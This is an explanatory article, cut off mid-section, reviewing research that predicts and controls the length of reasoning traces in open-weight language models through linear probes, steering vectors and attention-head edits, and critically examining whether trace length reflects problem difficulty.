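# Controlling the length of chain-of-thought reasoning through a model's internal activations, and what length says about difficulty

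## What reasoning traces, steering and difficulty mean

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it gives its answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. They measure its length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and don't count the final answer. Every token takes computing time, so a trace that continues long after reaching the solution is wasteful, but one that stops too early can end in a wrong answer. Several groups of researchers have changed the length by altering the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. Their experiments also bear on whether a long trace means the problem was hard for the model.

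This research needs access to a model's internals, so most of it uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of these models are fairly small, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to larger or closed models. Many of the studies use models distilled from R1, a large reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained these smaller models to imitate R1's output. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared five of these distilled models with five ordinary language models on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per response, and the ordinary ones 14.4. A larger fraction of the reasoning models' sentences expressed uncertainty, tried out an example, or dropped the current approach for another one (backtracking).

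### How a trace grows and ends

At each step the model processes all the text so far, both question and trace, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software uses these to pick a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The vocabulary includes an end-of-thinking token, and when the software picks it, the trace ends and the answer begins. According to *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025), this is how reasoning models typically stop reasoning.

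Nothing in this procedure requires a target length. Length results from many small stopping decisions, one per token. Write *p*ₜ for the probability of the end-of-thinking token at step *t*. The chance that a trace has exactly *n* tokens is then

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ) × *p*ₙ₊₁.

If the probability of stopping were 1 in 1,000 at every token, traces would average about 1,000 tokens. At 1 in 2,000 they would average about 2,000, even though the chance of continuing at each token would have risen only from 99.9% to 99.95%. In real traces the probability isn't constant. It is probably near zero halfway through an equation and jumps after a checked result. But the simplified case shows how a shift too small to notice in any one sentence can double a trace's length. It also shows why two runs on the same question can differ in length, and why experiments report averages.

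Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how steering a small distilled model's activations changed the logit of the end-of-thinking token. The logit rose when they steered towards shorter traces and fell when they steered towards longer ones, while the logits of randomly chosen tokens moved far less. An intervention could also lengthen the trace without changing that logit, for example by making the model backtrack more.

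### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A model computes scores for the next token by passing a vector (a list of numbers) for the current token through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at each layer for each token are its activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*).

Each layer contains two modules. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. Neither module replaces the vector. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, write the two steps in this way, with *r* for the vector that enters the layer and Norm for a rescaling:

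*r*′ = *r* + Attention(Norm(*r*))

*r*″ = *r*′ + FeedForward(Norm(*r*′))

The running sum is called the residual stream. Every layer only adds to it, so a researcher can add something too, and the later layers will process the addition along with everything else.

A linear probe estimates a quantity from a model's activation vector by taking a weighted sum of the vector's entries and adding a constant. To build one for trace length, a researcher runs the model on many questions and stores the activations from just before each trace begins, along with the trace's final length. The researcher then fits the probe to these pairs and tests it on new questions.

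Researchers use a steering vector to change a model's activations. They usually compute it as a difference in means, averaging the activations over one group of examples and subtracting the average over another group. Suppose a model's activations had only two entries, and long traces averaged (3, 1) and short ones (1, 1). The steering vector would be (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). Researchers multiply this vector by a number, the steering strength, and add the product to the residual stream while the model writes. At strength 0.5, they add (1, 0), which moves the state (2, 4) to (3, 4). At strength −0.5, the same state moves to (1, 4), in the direction of short traces. The second entry stays at 4 because the two groups have the same average in that entry.

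In a real model, the groups never differ in just one respect. If the long traces had come mostly from geometry problems, and the second entry happened to track geometry, the long traces' average might have been (3, 2). The vector would then be (2, 1), and steering with it would push towards geometry as well as length, because subtracting the averages doesn't separate the two.

Suppose that in the same toy model, the long traces average 2,000 tokens and the short ones 400. A probe that estimates length as 800 times the first entry, minus 400, fits both averages. It predicts 1,200 tokens for the state (2, 4) and 2,000 for the steered state (3, 4). This increase isn't evidence that steering works, because it follows from the arithmetic and would appear even if the model went on to write exactly the same trace as before. Testing the steering requires counting the tokens that the steered model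 actually writes.

### What probes and steering can establish

A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, explains how a probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the information. The probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property (for trace length, this might be the number of words in the question), or the later layers may never read that part of the vector. A flexible enough probe can even fit noise, so the survey recommends fitting the same probe to random labels and reporting how much better it does on the real ones.

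*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a good example of a model failing to use information present in its activations. Researchers took trials that a model had answered incorrectly and trained a linear probe on its final layer to predict the right answer. In one condition, the probe succeeded 74% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

Steering is stronger evidence because it is an intervention. If adding a vector makes traces longer, that direction can change trace length. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls such a direction a "control handle", as opposed to an internal variable that the model uses in its own computation.

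The difference matters most when the steering is strong. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) studied an internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that earlier researchers had linked to declining to answer questions about unfamiliar people and things. Strong steering, which pushed the feature outside its natural range, made the model decline far more often, but setting the feature to values it takes on ordinary questions barely changed anything. Edits outside the natural range may set off processing that the model does not ordinarily do. In the toy model, a strength of 5 would move the state (2, 4) to (12, 4). If the first entry stays between about 1 and 3 in natural traces, a long trace written from 12 is little evidence of how the model writes long traces without steering.

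Che and Li propose tests that stay with natural values. A researcher copies the feature's value from an input that shows the behaviour into a matched input that does not, and measures how much of the behaviour comes along. This tests whether the feature is sufficient. Copying in reverse, and measuring how much of the behaviour disappears, tests whether the model depends on the feature. The results can diverge: for a direction that separates known from unknown entities, Llama 3.1 8B showed a strong effect when they installed the value and a weak one when they removed it, and Gemma showed roughly the opposite. (A weak effect of removal is not proof that the model ignores the feature, since the same information may sit in several places at once.)

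*Thinking Leakage* (2026) studies hybrid models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Further training of the no-trace mode shifted its activations towards those of the trace mode. Adding that shift to the original model's activations, without changing its weights, reproduced most of the accuracy gain from training. The shift is therefore sufficient for most of the gain, but the steering result doesn't show whether the trained models depend on it. Similarly, a probe that predicts trace length well and a steering vector that changes it do not show, even together, that the unaltered model uses that direction to set the length of its traces.

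Steering may also change the length of a trace simply by disturbing the model. Any large enough vector does this, and a disturbed model may ramble until it reaches the token limit or stop at once. The random-direction control repeats the intervention with a random vector of equal size. If the length changes just as much, the effect can't be attributed to the chosen direction. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered the content of stories, a random direction lowered the targeted measure by 6.58 percentage points. The chosen direction still differed from the random one by 23.70 points when pushed one way and 17.78 points when pushed the other, so the steering result holds, although one random vector is a very small sample of the possible directions.

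Beating a random vector is also a fairly weak test. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares directions of equal size by how well they induce a given task. In Llama, the vector for that task had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.085. In Qwen, the task's own vector scored 0.544, above a random vector's 0.175 but below three non-random comparison directions, which scored between 0.612 and 0.665. Many of the length experiments use models built from Qwen.

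Raj adds stricter controls, including a vector computed from the same examples with shuffled labels and another that disturbs unrelated output as much as the learned vector does. The learned vectors also outperformed these controls across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. However, some of the steered models did worse on tests that weren't used to choose the steering strength, a loss that an experiment would miss if it reported only the change in length.

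Researchers can also control length without touching the activations. They can ask for a short or long trace in the prompt, force a stop by inserting the end-of-thinking token at a limit, or keep the model reasoning by suppressing that token and appending the word "Wait". The last two techniques together make up budget forcing, a method from the 2025 s1 paper by Muennighoff and colleagues. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) repeats the "Wait" step many times to lengthen a trace. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul report in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?* that budget forcing helps in some cases but not in others.

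### Length, difficulty and load

How much a model wrote, how hard the problem was, and how much work the model needed to do are different things, though they are easy to confuse. Only the first, trace length, is a simple count.

Many experiments measure difficulty with human labels, such as the five levels in MATH, a widely used collection of mathematics problems. Others use the success rate, the share of correct answers over many runs of one model or over many models. For problems with a known procedure, one can count algorithmic steps. For example, multiplying two three-digit numbers by the school method takes 9 single-digit products, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100.

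Different measures of difficulty can rank the same problems in opposite orders. Ten-digit multiplication takes many steps but no insight, whereas a competition problem may take only four lines once someone has seen the trick, and a teacher would still label it harder. Success rates also depend on what the model knows. If it never learned the date of an obscure battle, it will nearly always get the date wrong, and more reasoning won't help.

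Reasoning load is the computation a particular model needs to answer a problem correctly. It depends on the model as well as the problem, since a model that has memorised the answer needs almost no computation, while another has to work the answer out. Nobody can observe load directly, but one stand-in is the minimum sufficient budget, the smallest number of tokens from the start of a trace after which the model already answers correctly. If a model writes 2,000 tokens but would have answered correctly after 600, its minimum sufficient budget is 600, which is probably a better guide to the load than the full trace length.

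The other 1,400 tokens are overthinking, which is reasoning beyond what the answer needs. The model sometimes even loses a correct answer it had already reached. Underthinking is stopping or changing approach before a line of reasoning has gone far enough. Neither depends on length alone. A model that uses 5,000 tokens to try six approaches and abandons each too soon is underthinking, while a model that uses 300 tokens to add 2 and 3 is overthinking.

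Sun and colleagues build a steering vector by subtracting the average activation of short traces from that of long ones. Sheng and colleagues build theirs by subtracting the average for the easiest MATH problems from the averages for harder ones. Steering with either vector changes trace length. But harder problems tend to get longer traces, so each vector probably reflects both length and difficulty, and we can't tell which property caused the change.

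One question is whether researchers can control the length of a trace through the model's internal activations, and how doing so affects accuracy. Another is whether trace length measures reasoning load. If researchers can halve a trace without losing accuracy, the model did not need all of it, which makes it harder to assume that length measures load.

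## Steering with a direction taken from long and short traces

Sun and colleagues found that accuracy in the models distilled from R1 tended to fall as traces grew past 2,000 tokens, but that it was also low among the very shortest traces. The drop among the shortest traces was about 20 points on the level 5 problems in MATH, the hardest in that collection, and they report a similar drop on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. This is unexpected if a model writes more when a problem is harder, because its shortest traces should then belong to its easiest problems, and it should get nearly all of those right.

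The drop affects fewer traces than this suggests. The 8B model (8 billion parameters) answered 85.5% of the level 5 problems correctly overall, but only 78.6% in the shortest 5% of its traces, which averaged 618 tokens. In the shortest 10%, it was right 88.8% of the time, so the traces just above the bottom 5% must have been right about 99% of the time. On their shortest traces, the 14B model's accuracy was less than a point below its overall accuracy, and the 1.5B model's was higher (91.5%, against 75.5% overall). On GSM8K, all three models were more accurate on their shortest traces than on average. A short trace is therefore usually a sign of a correct answer, and the drop in accuracy is mostly limited to a small group of extremely short traces. The 20-point drop presumably comes from an even smaller group.

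### Computing the direction

To find out what inside the model produces very short traces, Sun and colleagues ran each model on 2,000 GSM8K training problems. They put traces of more than 1,000 tokens in one group and traces of fewer than 100 in another, and left out the rest. At each layer, they averaged the residual-stream vectors over the tokens of each trace, then averaged the results over all traces in each group, so that every trace in a group had equal weight regardless of its length.

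For *N* long traces, where trace *i* has *T*ᵢ tokens and *r*(*i*, *t*) is the vector at token *t*, the calculation at one layer is

mean(long) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*T*ᵢ) Σₜ *r*(*i*, *t*)

*v* = mean(long) − mean(short)

The result *v* is a difference in means. Sun and colleagues computed it at two places in every layer, just after the attention module has added its output to the residual stream and just after the feed-forward network has done so. To steer, they add the matching vector at each place, multiplied by the steering strength α:

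*r*′ ← *r*′ + α *v*(attention)

*r*″ ← *r*″ + α *v*(feed-forward)

They report results for the attention vectors and the feed-forward vectors separately, and the two sets behave much alike.

The steering strengths range from −0.08 to 0.08, but a vector is added at every layer, and these additions accumulate in the residual stream. In a 32-layer model, adding the same vector at each layer with strength 0.08 would give a total of 2.56 times that vector. The actual vectors differ between layers, so the total will be different, but the accumulated change in the upper layers could easily exceed the gap between an average short trace and an average long one, and may take the model outside its natural range.

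### What steering did to length and accuracy

Sun and colleagues tested the vectors on three distilled models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used the first 200 problems of the GSM8K test set and 140 level 5 problems from MATH, 20 from each of its seven subject categories. If a trace reached 8,192 tokens on GSM8K or 16,384 on MATH, they prompted the model to give its answer immediately.

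Steering with the vectors changed trace length as intended in all three models and on both sets of problems. Negative strengths shortened the traces and lowered accuracy. Positive strengths lengthened the traces, but their effect on accuracy depended on the model. On GSM8K, the 8B model gained about 10 points, the 14B model also improved, and the 1.5B model lost about 10 points. On the MATH problems there was no clear trend, though moderate steering sometimes seemed to raise accuracy and strong steering often lowered it.

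The ten-point difference on GSM8K is 20 problems out of 200, which is too many to attribute to chance. The MATH results are less clear because, with only 140 problems and accuracy around 85%, sampling error alone is about 3 points. A real benefit of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

It's also unclear why the smallest model got worse. It may have overthought, reasoning its way out of correct answers, or the added vector may have disrupted its computation. Disruption could also explain the accuracy losses at negative strengths. The test compares different strengths of one vector and has no random-direction control, so we can't tell how much accuracy would have dropped with any vector of the same size.

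One of the paper's worked examples shows that steering can change the content of a trace as well as its length. The problem asks what percentage of a 20-student dance class takes hip-hop, if 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remainder take jazz, and everyone else takes hip-hop. Without steering, the 8B model calculated in its trace that 4 students take contemporary, 4 of the remaining 16 take jazz, and the other 12 take hip-hop, which is 60% of the class. At strength −0.04, the trace only listed steps, such as finding how many students remain, and the model did the calculations in its final answer. At strength 0.04, the model worked out the same numbers and then redid the problem with fractions. It added 1/5 and 1/4, even though the quarter applied only to the remaining students, and had to work out why the results disagreed. All three versions reached the right answer.

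In this example, steering at −0.04 shortened the trace partly by moving the arithmetic into the answer, so the total output shrank by less than the trace did. The model stopped doing sums in its trace, whereas a person asked to write less might do the same sums in fewer words.

### Which layers matter

Sun and colleagues then steered one layer at a time on GSM8K, using the feed-forward vectors at strengths of 1 and −1. At strength 1, adding the vector would turn the average state of a short trace into that of a long one at that layer. Steering the middle layers changed length and accuracy the most, so the researchers conclude that these layers have a key role in regulating length.

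This result could also arise because each layer's vector has its own size, so strength 1 is a bigger push at some layers than at others. The middle layers may also be where any disturbance has a large effect on the text that follows. A random-direction control at each layer would test both possibilities. If random vectors also had their largest effects in the middle layers, the experiment would have located a sensitive region, which isn't necessarily where the model represents length.

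### Removing the direction from attention heads

Steering adds the same vector at every token for every problem. Sun and colleagues wanted a more selective way to correct overly short traces, so they changed some of the model's weights. They call this edit ThinkEdit.

The attention module in each layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the information it gathers by its own output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. A head's contribution is therefore a vector that researchers can compare with the length direction at the same layer.

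Sun and colleagues averaged each head's contribution over the tokens of every short trace and then over all the short traces. Call this average *c*, and write *u* for the attention vector *v* rescaled to length 1. The head's score is the projection of *c* onto the short direction:

score = *c* · (−*u*)

In the toy model with two-entry activations, the steering vector was (2, 0), so *u* is (1, 0) and the short direction is (−1, 0). A head that adds (−0.5, 0.3) on average scores 0.5. A head that adds (0.1, 2) scores −0.1. Its contribution is much larger, but almost none of it lies along the length direction. In the real models, only a few heads had high scores, and they clustered in the middle layers.

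They selected the 4% of heads with the highest scores and changed each one's output matrix *W* as follows, where *I* is the identity matrix:

*W* ← *W*(*I* − *uu*ᵀ)

The new matrix produces the same output as before, minus the part along *u*. The head that added (−0.5, 0.3) now adds (0, 0.3). The edit changes 0.2% of the model's parameters and needs no further training.

The edit removes contributions towards both short and long traces, which affects what it can tell us. If the same head would have added (0.4, 0.3) at some other token, pushing towards a long trace, it now adds (0, 0.3) there too. Sun and colleagues describe the edit as removing the short-reasoning component, which is right on average for the traces they scored, but the formula removes the component whatever its sign.

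The scores also come only from short traces. A head that made the same contribution to every trace, long or short, could therefore score highly without explaining why some traces are shorter than others. Comparing each head's average contribution in short and long traces would have ruled this out.

### Accuracy and length after the edit

Sun and colleagues tested the edited models on five sets of mathematics problems, averaging ten runs of each set. They left "Please reason step by step" out of the prompts to see how the models reason without being told to. The very short traces they set out to fix may therefore be less common in ordinary use. The table gives results for GSM8K and the level 5 problems in MATH, before and after editing 4% of heads.

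| Model | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K trace length (tokens) | MATH level 5 accuracy (%) | MATH level 5 trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 79.2 → 84.6 | 768 → 1,127 | 75.5 → 75.1 | 6,360 → 5,522 |
| 8B | 82.3 → 89.4 | 597 → 928 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 4,789 → 4,774 |
| 14B | 90.8 → 93.8 | 355 → 538 | 90.3 → 91.0 | 4,306 → 4,244 |
| 32B | 93.0 → 95.3 | 306 → 446 | 91.3 → 91.3 | 4,101 → 3,821 |

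On GSM8K every model became more accurate, and its traces grew by about half. On the hard problems accuracy barely moved.

In the published version, Sun and colleagues report an overall gain of 3.34 percentage points. The gains they list for the three smaller models average about 2.9 points, and half of that comes from the 1.5B model on a set of multiple-choice elementary mathematics questions, where accuracy rose from 68.5% to 90.7%. Without that case, the average gain is about 1.5 points. When they read the outputs, they found that the unedited model sometimes lost marks by ignoring the multiple-choice format, so at least some of the gain in that case reflects better formatting rather than better reasoning.

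For the shortest 5% of traces, accuracy rose by 6.39 points on average. The 8B model improved most on the hard MATH problems, from 78.6% to 95.8%. However, the shortest 5% does not contain the same traces before and after the edit. If the edit only lengthened some wrong traces enough to move them out of this group, the group's accuracy would rise even if the model solved no more problems. This is probably not the main explanation for the 8B model, because its accuracy on the whole set rose by 1.0 point, and a real gain of 17 points on 5% of the traces would account for 0.9 of that.

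On GSM8K, by contrast, about three quarters of the 8B model's improvement came from traces outside the shortest fifth, so the edit helped more than just the shortest ones.

Longer traces alone don't explain the gains either. Sun and colleagues compared the edit with simply appending "Wait" to any trace of fewer than 500 tokens. In the 8B model on GSM8K, appending "Wait" increased the average length of the shortest 5% of traces from 73 tokens to 132, but accuracy stayed at about 88%. A milder version of the edit, affecting only 2% of heads, increased the average to just 93 tokens, yet accuracy was 97%, so the content of the traces must have mattered more than their length.

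On the hard level 5 problems, the edit shortened the 1.5B model's traces by 13% and the 32B model's by 7%, with almost no change in accuracy. This is the oddest of the results, because removing a push towards short traces should make traces longer, or at least not shorter. Sun and colleagues report a net change in length of −0.27% across the three smaller models and all five sets, and take this as a sign that the edit selectively lengthens short traces. That figure pools the token counts, so the hard problems, whose traces are much longer, dominate it and hide the growth on GSM8K.

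The formula suggests one possible reason for the shrinkage. The selected heads push towards short traces when the model is writing a short trace about a grade-school problem. In a long trace about a hard problem, they might push towards long ones, and the edit would remove that push too. Measuring the same heads' contributions on the level 5 problems would show whether they push both ways. If they do, the name "short-reasoning heads" describes their behaviour on GSM8K, not a fixed function.

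### What else differs between the two groups

Sun and colleagues conclude that a linear direction in the model's activations governs reasoning length. Their steering test supports a narrower claim, that adding this direction changes length. But they grouped the traces by length, so the long and short traces come from different problems and differ in other ways too.

Besides length, the obvious difference between the two groups is how hard the problems are. The vector may move the model towards the state it is in when a problem is hard, and the model may then write more, as it would for a hard problem. Because both groups come from GSM8K, they differ less in difficulty than grade-school and competition problems would.

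The long and short traces also differ in style. A trace of fewer than 100 tokens has little room for worked arithmetic, and Sun and colleagues describe the problematic traces as abstract and high-level. The dance-class example fits this well, since the model switched from doing calculations to planning at a negative strength. If the vector mainly separates planning from calculating, accuracy may fall at negative strengths because the calculations are missing, and a trace that kept them but used fewer words might be just as accurate.

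The two groups also differ in token position, which is easier to overlook. Short traces have at most 99 tokens, so in a trace of more than 1,000 tokens, more than nine-tenths of the average comes from positions that no short trace reaches. Models may well represent how far into a text they are, and then part of the vector would represent "late in the trace". It's hard to guess what adding that part would do. It might make the model continue, since it has seen many long traces that were still going at that point, or it might make it finish sooner.

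Each of these possibilities has a fairly simple test. A researcher could remove position by computing both averages from only the first 99 tokens. If the resulting vector still lengthened traces, position would not be the explanation. Reading the activations from the question alone, before the trace begins, removes position and the trace's style but not difficulty.

A model can write traces of different lengths on the same problem, so a researcher could control for difficulty by sampling each problem many times, subtracting the average activation for its short traces from the average for its long ones, and then averaging those differences over problems. Each problem would count equally on both sides of the subtraction, so its difficulty would cancel out. This would not remove differences in style, because the long and short traces on one problem could still be different kinds of text. Vectors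 built from a wordy and a concise solution to the same problem come closer to isolating length, and in some experiments they have shortened traces without the loss of accuracy that Sun and colleagues saw at every negative steering strength.

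## Predicting trace length from the model's activations

Sun and colleagues averaged activations over whole traces, so their length direction also picked up position and style. Sheng and colleagues instead used activations from before the model began its trace. They could roughly predict the trace's length from these, and concluded that reasoning models plan this length in advance. But a length can be predictable without being planned, just as a marble's speed when it leaves your hand predicts where it will stop even though nothing in the marble represents the stopping place.

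### Estimating length before the trace begins

A reasoning model's prompt ends with a start-of-thinking token, which opens the trace. Sheng and colleagues used the residual-stream vectors at this token, for the questions in MATH, to fit a linear probe for trace length at each layer. Their method was Lasso regression, which chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ · *w* − *b*)² + α Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|

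Here *h*ᵢ is the vector for question *i* and *y*ᵢ is the length of its trace. The first sum measures how badly the probe predicts the training questions. The second sum, the penalty, grows with the size of the weights, so Lasso sets many of them to zero and keeps those that improve the predictions by more than they add to the penalty. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit chance patterns in the training questions. Sheng and colleagues set α to 10, trained the probe on nine tenths of MATH and tested it on the rest.

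The correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team that isn't an R1 distillation. For one of the Qwen models the correlation was 0.84, which means the probe accounts for about 70% of the variation in length (0.84² ≈ 0.71). A distilled Llama model gave similar results. Deeper layers generally gave better predictions.

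That is a strong result, but MATH mixes very easy problems with very hard ones, and a probe could do well just by telling them apart. Suppose half the questions are easy, with traces averaging 1,000 tokens, and half are hard, averaging 5,000, and that lengths within each half have a standard deviation of 1,000. A probe that only distinguished easy questions from hard ones would reach a correlation of 0.89, even though it would predict the same length for every hard question. Sheng and colleagues report only the pooled correlation. Computing it separately within each of the five MATH levels would show how well their probe predicts length among problems of the same level.

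*Fuel Gauge* (2026) predicts trace length in models that take images as well as text, and attributes this predictability to difficulty. In training, once an answer is good enough, more reasoning earns little extra reward and moves the model further from its starting point, which the training penalises. Traces therefore end up about as long as the problem requires. On this account, a length probe works because the activations reflect how hard the question is. They may even reflect how hard it is for people, since *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) finds that trace length follows human difficulty more closely than it follows the model's own success.

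### A direction built from difficulty labels

Sheng and colleagues looked next for a direction in the activations that they could use for steering. They grouped the MATH questions by difficulty level and, at each layer, subtracted the average vector for level 1 from the average for each harder level:

*r*ᵢ = mean(level *i*) − mean(level 1), for *i* = 2, 3, 4, 5

The four vectors point in almost the same direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For these vectors it is about 0.99 at the layer where it is highest, and in the Qwen-based models it averages above 0.9 at every layer. The vectors also get longer as difficulty increases, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the model writes at each level. Sheng and colleagues infer that the model uses one direction for all levels and that the distance along it sets the amount of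 reasoning.

Part of this agreement comes from the method, because each of the four vectors is calculated by subtracting the same level 1 average. Even if the five averages were unrelated random vectors of equal size, the differences would have cosines of about 0.5. If the level 1 average were far from the others, the cosines would be high however the others were arranged. For example, with averages of (0, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 1) for levels 1, 2 and 3, the two differences have a cosine of 0.995, although the step from level 2 to level 3 is at right angles to the step from level 1 to level 2. The vectors' length grows steadily, which makes such an extreme case unlikely. Comparing the steps between neighbouring levels would show whether they point in the same direction.

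To steer, Sheng and colleagues averaged the four vectors and added the result *r*, multiplied by the steering strength λ, at every layer and every token:

*h*′ = *h* + λ*r*

They varied λ from −0.2 to 0.2. On the mathematics sets, negative values shortened the traces and generally lowered accuracy, while positive values lengthened the traces. The final answers stayed about the same length. The effect also appeared, with exceptions, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each cell below gives the average trace length in tokens, then accuracy.

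| Model | λ = −0.2 | No steering | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B | 1,022; 5.7% | 6,998; 33.9% | 8,380; 40.3% |
| Distilled 14B | 886; 15.4% | 6,366; 50.8% | 5,137; 50.2% |
| Distilled 32B | 266; 17.4% | 5,882; 55.8% | 7,274; 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490; 48.4% | 8,088; 60.6% | 9,863; 55.9% |

At λ = −0.2, the three distilled models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. A model whose only problem was too little reasoning should still score about 25%, so these models must often have failed to give a usable answer. Unlike the other models, the 14B model produced shorter traces when Sheng and colleagues steered it towards longer ones, both on this test and on a set of programming tasks.

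With milder steering towards short traces, Sheng and colleagues cut trace length substantially with little or no loss of accuracy on level 1 MATH problems and on 100 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The 1.5B model's score on predicting program outputs rose from 8.7% to 26.3% at λ = −0.2. Without steering, it had often reasoned for so long that it stopped following the instructions or reached the token limit.

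Steering towards longer traces raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 50.42% to 55.00% in the 7B model, from 61.25% to 67.08% in the 14B model and from 63.75% to 67.50% in the 32B model. The 1.5B model and QwQ-32B each gained 1.25 percentage points. On MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, no model gained more than 0.62 points, and on OlympiadBench, another competition set, none gained more than 0.83.

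Each AIME score is based on 240 answers, from eight runs per problem, and the 7B model's gain amounts to 11 more correct answers. Random sampling alone can move such a score by up to about 3 points. Sheng and colleagues don't give the steering strength behind the gains, and if they chose the best of several strengths for each model, chance would have inflated the results. The noise is visible in the distilled Llama model's scores, which were 38.96% without steering and 38.75%, 37.08%, 42.50% and 41.67% at four increasing positive strengths. The AIME results therefore suggest that longer traces help but don't establish by how much.

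Sheng and colleagues didn't steer with random vectors of the same size. Positive and negative steering had opposite effects on length, which is some evidence that the vector's direction matters, because a general disturbance would more likely change length the same way with either sign. But at strengths that push accuracy below guessing, disturbance is surely part of the effect.

The other problem is that *r* comes from difficulty labels, so it can't separate length from difficulty, and a random vector wouldn't solve this. Sheng and colleagues also fed the vectors into their length probe and found that it mostly gave positive predictions, which they take as further support. But for a linear probe, *r*ᵢ · *w* equals the average predicted length for level *i* minus the average for level 1. This is positive for any probe that predicts longer traces for harder questions, so the check adds nothing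 to what the probe had already shown.

### The effect on the end-of-thinking token

Steering towards longer traces lowers the logit of the end-of-thinking token, which explains part of the change in length. The logit of the token that ends the whole response changes much less.

The drop need not be big. At a sampling temperature of 1, lowering a token's logit by *d* multiplies its odds by *e*⁻ᵈ, so a drop of 0.69 halves them. That is enough to double the average trace length if the chance of stopping is small and constant. A vector whose only effect was to lower this logit slightly could therefore produce much longer traces.

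To test whether the logit alone explains their results, Sheng and colleagues scaled it in unsteered models. Doubling it on MATH500 cut the 7B model's average trace from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but its final answers grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy fell from 92.2% to 56.2%. The model presumably carried on reasoning after closing its trace. Doubling the logit had little effect in the 14B and 32B models. Multiplying it by 0.8 made traces in every model run on for thousands of tokens, often to the limit, and accuracy fell to almost zero. Sheng and colleagues conclude that changes in the logit result from planning rather than cause it.

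The conclusion doesn't follow, because the effect of multiplying a logit depends on its size and sign. Multiplying a logit of 20 by 0.8 lowers it to 16, which divides the odds of stopping by about 55 just when the model was about to stop. Doubling a logit of −5 gives −10, which makes stopping less likely. Steering shifted the logit by much smaller amounts. The proper comparison would be to add a fixed number to the logit at every token, chosen to match the average shift under steering.

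One of the paper's worked examples gives better evidence that steering does more than end the trace early. The problem is to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. Without steering, the distilled 32B model grouped the terms into 50 pairs that each sum to −1 and got −50. It then checked the result by summing the odd and even numbers separately, and again with a formula, using 2,253 tokens in all. With steering, it paired the terms once and answered in a few sentences. A higher chance of stopping could explain the missing checks, but it wouldn't explain why the traces also began differently. The steered trace opened by describing the pattern, while the unsteered one opened with "Okay, so I have this problem".

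Sheng and colleagues also found that steering towards longer traces raised the logits of words that often signal reflection. But the reported increase for "Wait" is less than one ten-millionth, which is far too small to affect what the model writes.

### Estimating how much is left

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller set of checks on a length probe. The researchers worked mainly with three ordinary instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, made by Meta (Llama), Ai2 (Olmo) and Mistral. These models don't write a separate reasoning trace, so length here means the length of the whole response. The researchers discarded every response that reached 1,024 tokens, which removed few responses on GSM8K but about a third on a set of longer reasoning problems. The results therefore provide little evidence about very long outputs.

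One of their probes reads the activations at the end of the prompt and predicts the total length *T*. On the five sets of natural-language questions, its average error in tokens was between 0.57 and 0.88 times the error from always guessing the median length. For Llama on GSM8K, they also tested how well *T* could be predicted from just the question's length and the words in it.

| Prediction of response length (Llama, GSM8K) | Average error (tokens) |
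|---|---|
| Always guess the median | 58.7 |
| Length of the question | 52.4 |
| Words in the question | 52.0 |
| Length and words together | 50.5 |
| Probe on the activations | 42.3 |
| Other responses to the same question | 34.8 |

Surface features lowered the error by 8.2 tokens and the probe lowered it by 16.4, so half of the probe's improvement is possible without access to the model. The other half may come from information about the question that word counts miss, such as how many steps the solution takes. The activations at this point are computed from the prompt alone, so a better text-based predictor would probably narrow the gap.

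The last row of the table comes from sampling ten new responses to each question and predicting each one's length from the other nine. Random sampling makes length vary even for the same question, so no probe that predicts from the prompt could get its error below about 30 to 35 tokens. The probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement over a constant guess, and the surface features achieved 34%.

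Merzouk and colleagues trained a second probe to estimate, at each token *t* of the response, how many tokens remain:

*rem*ₜ = *T* − *t*

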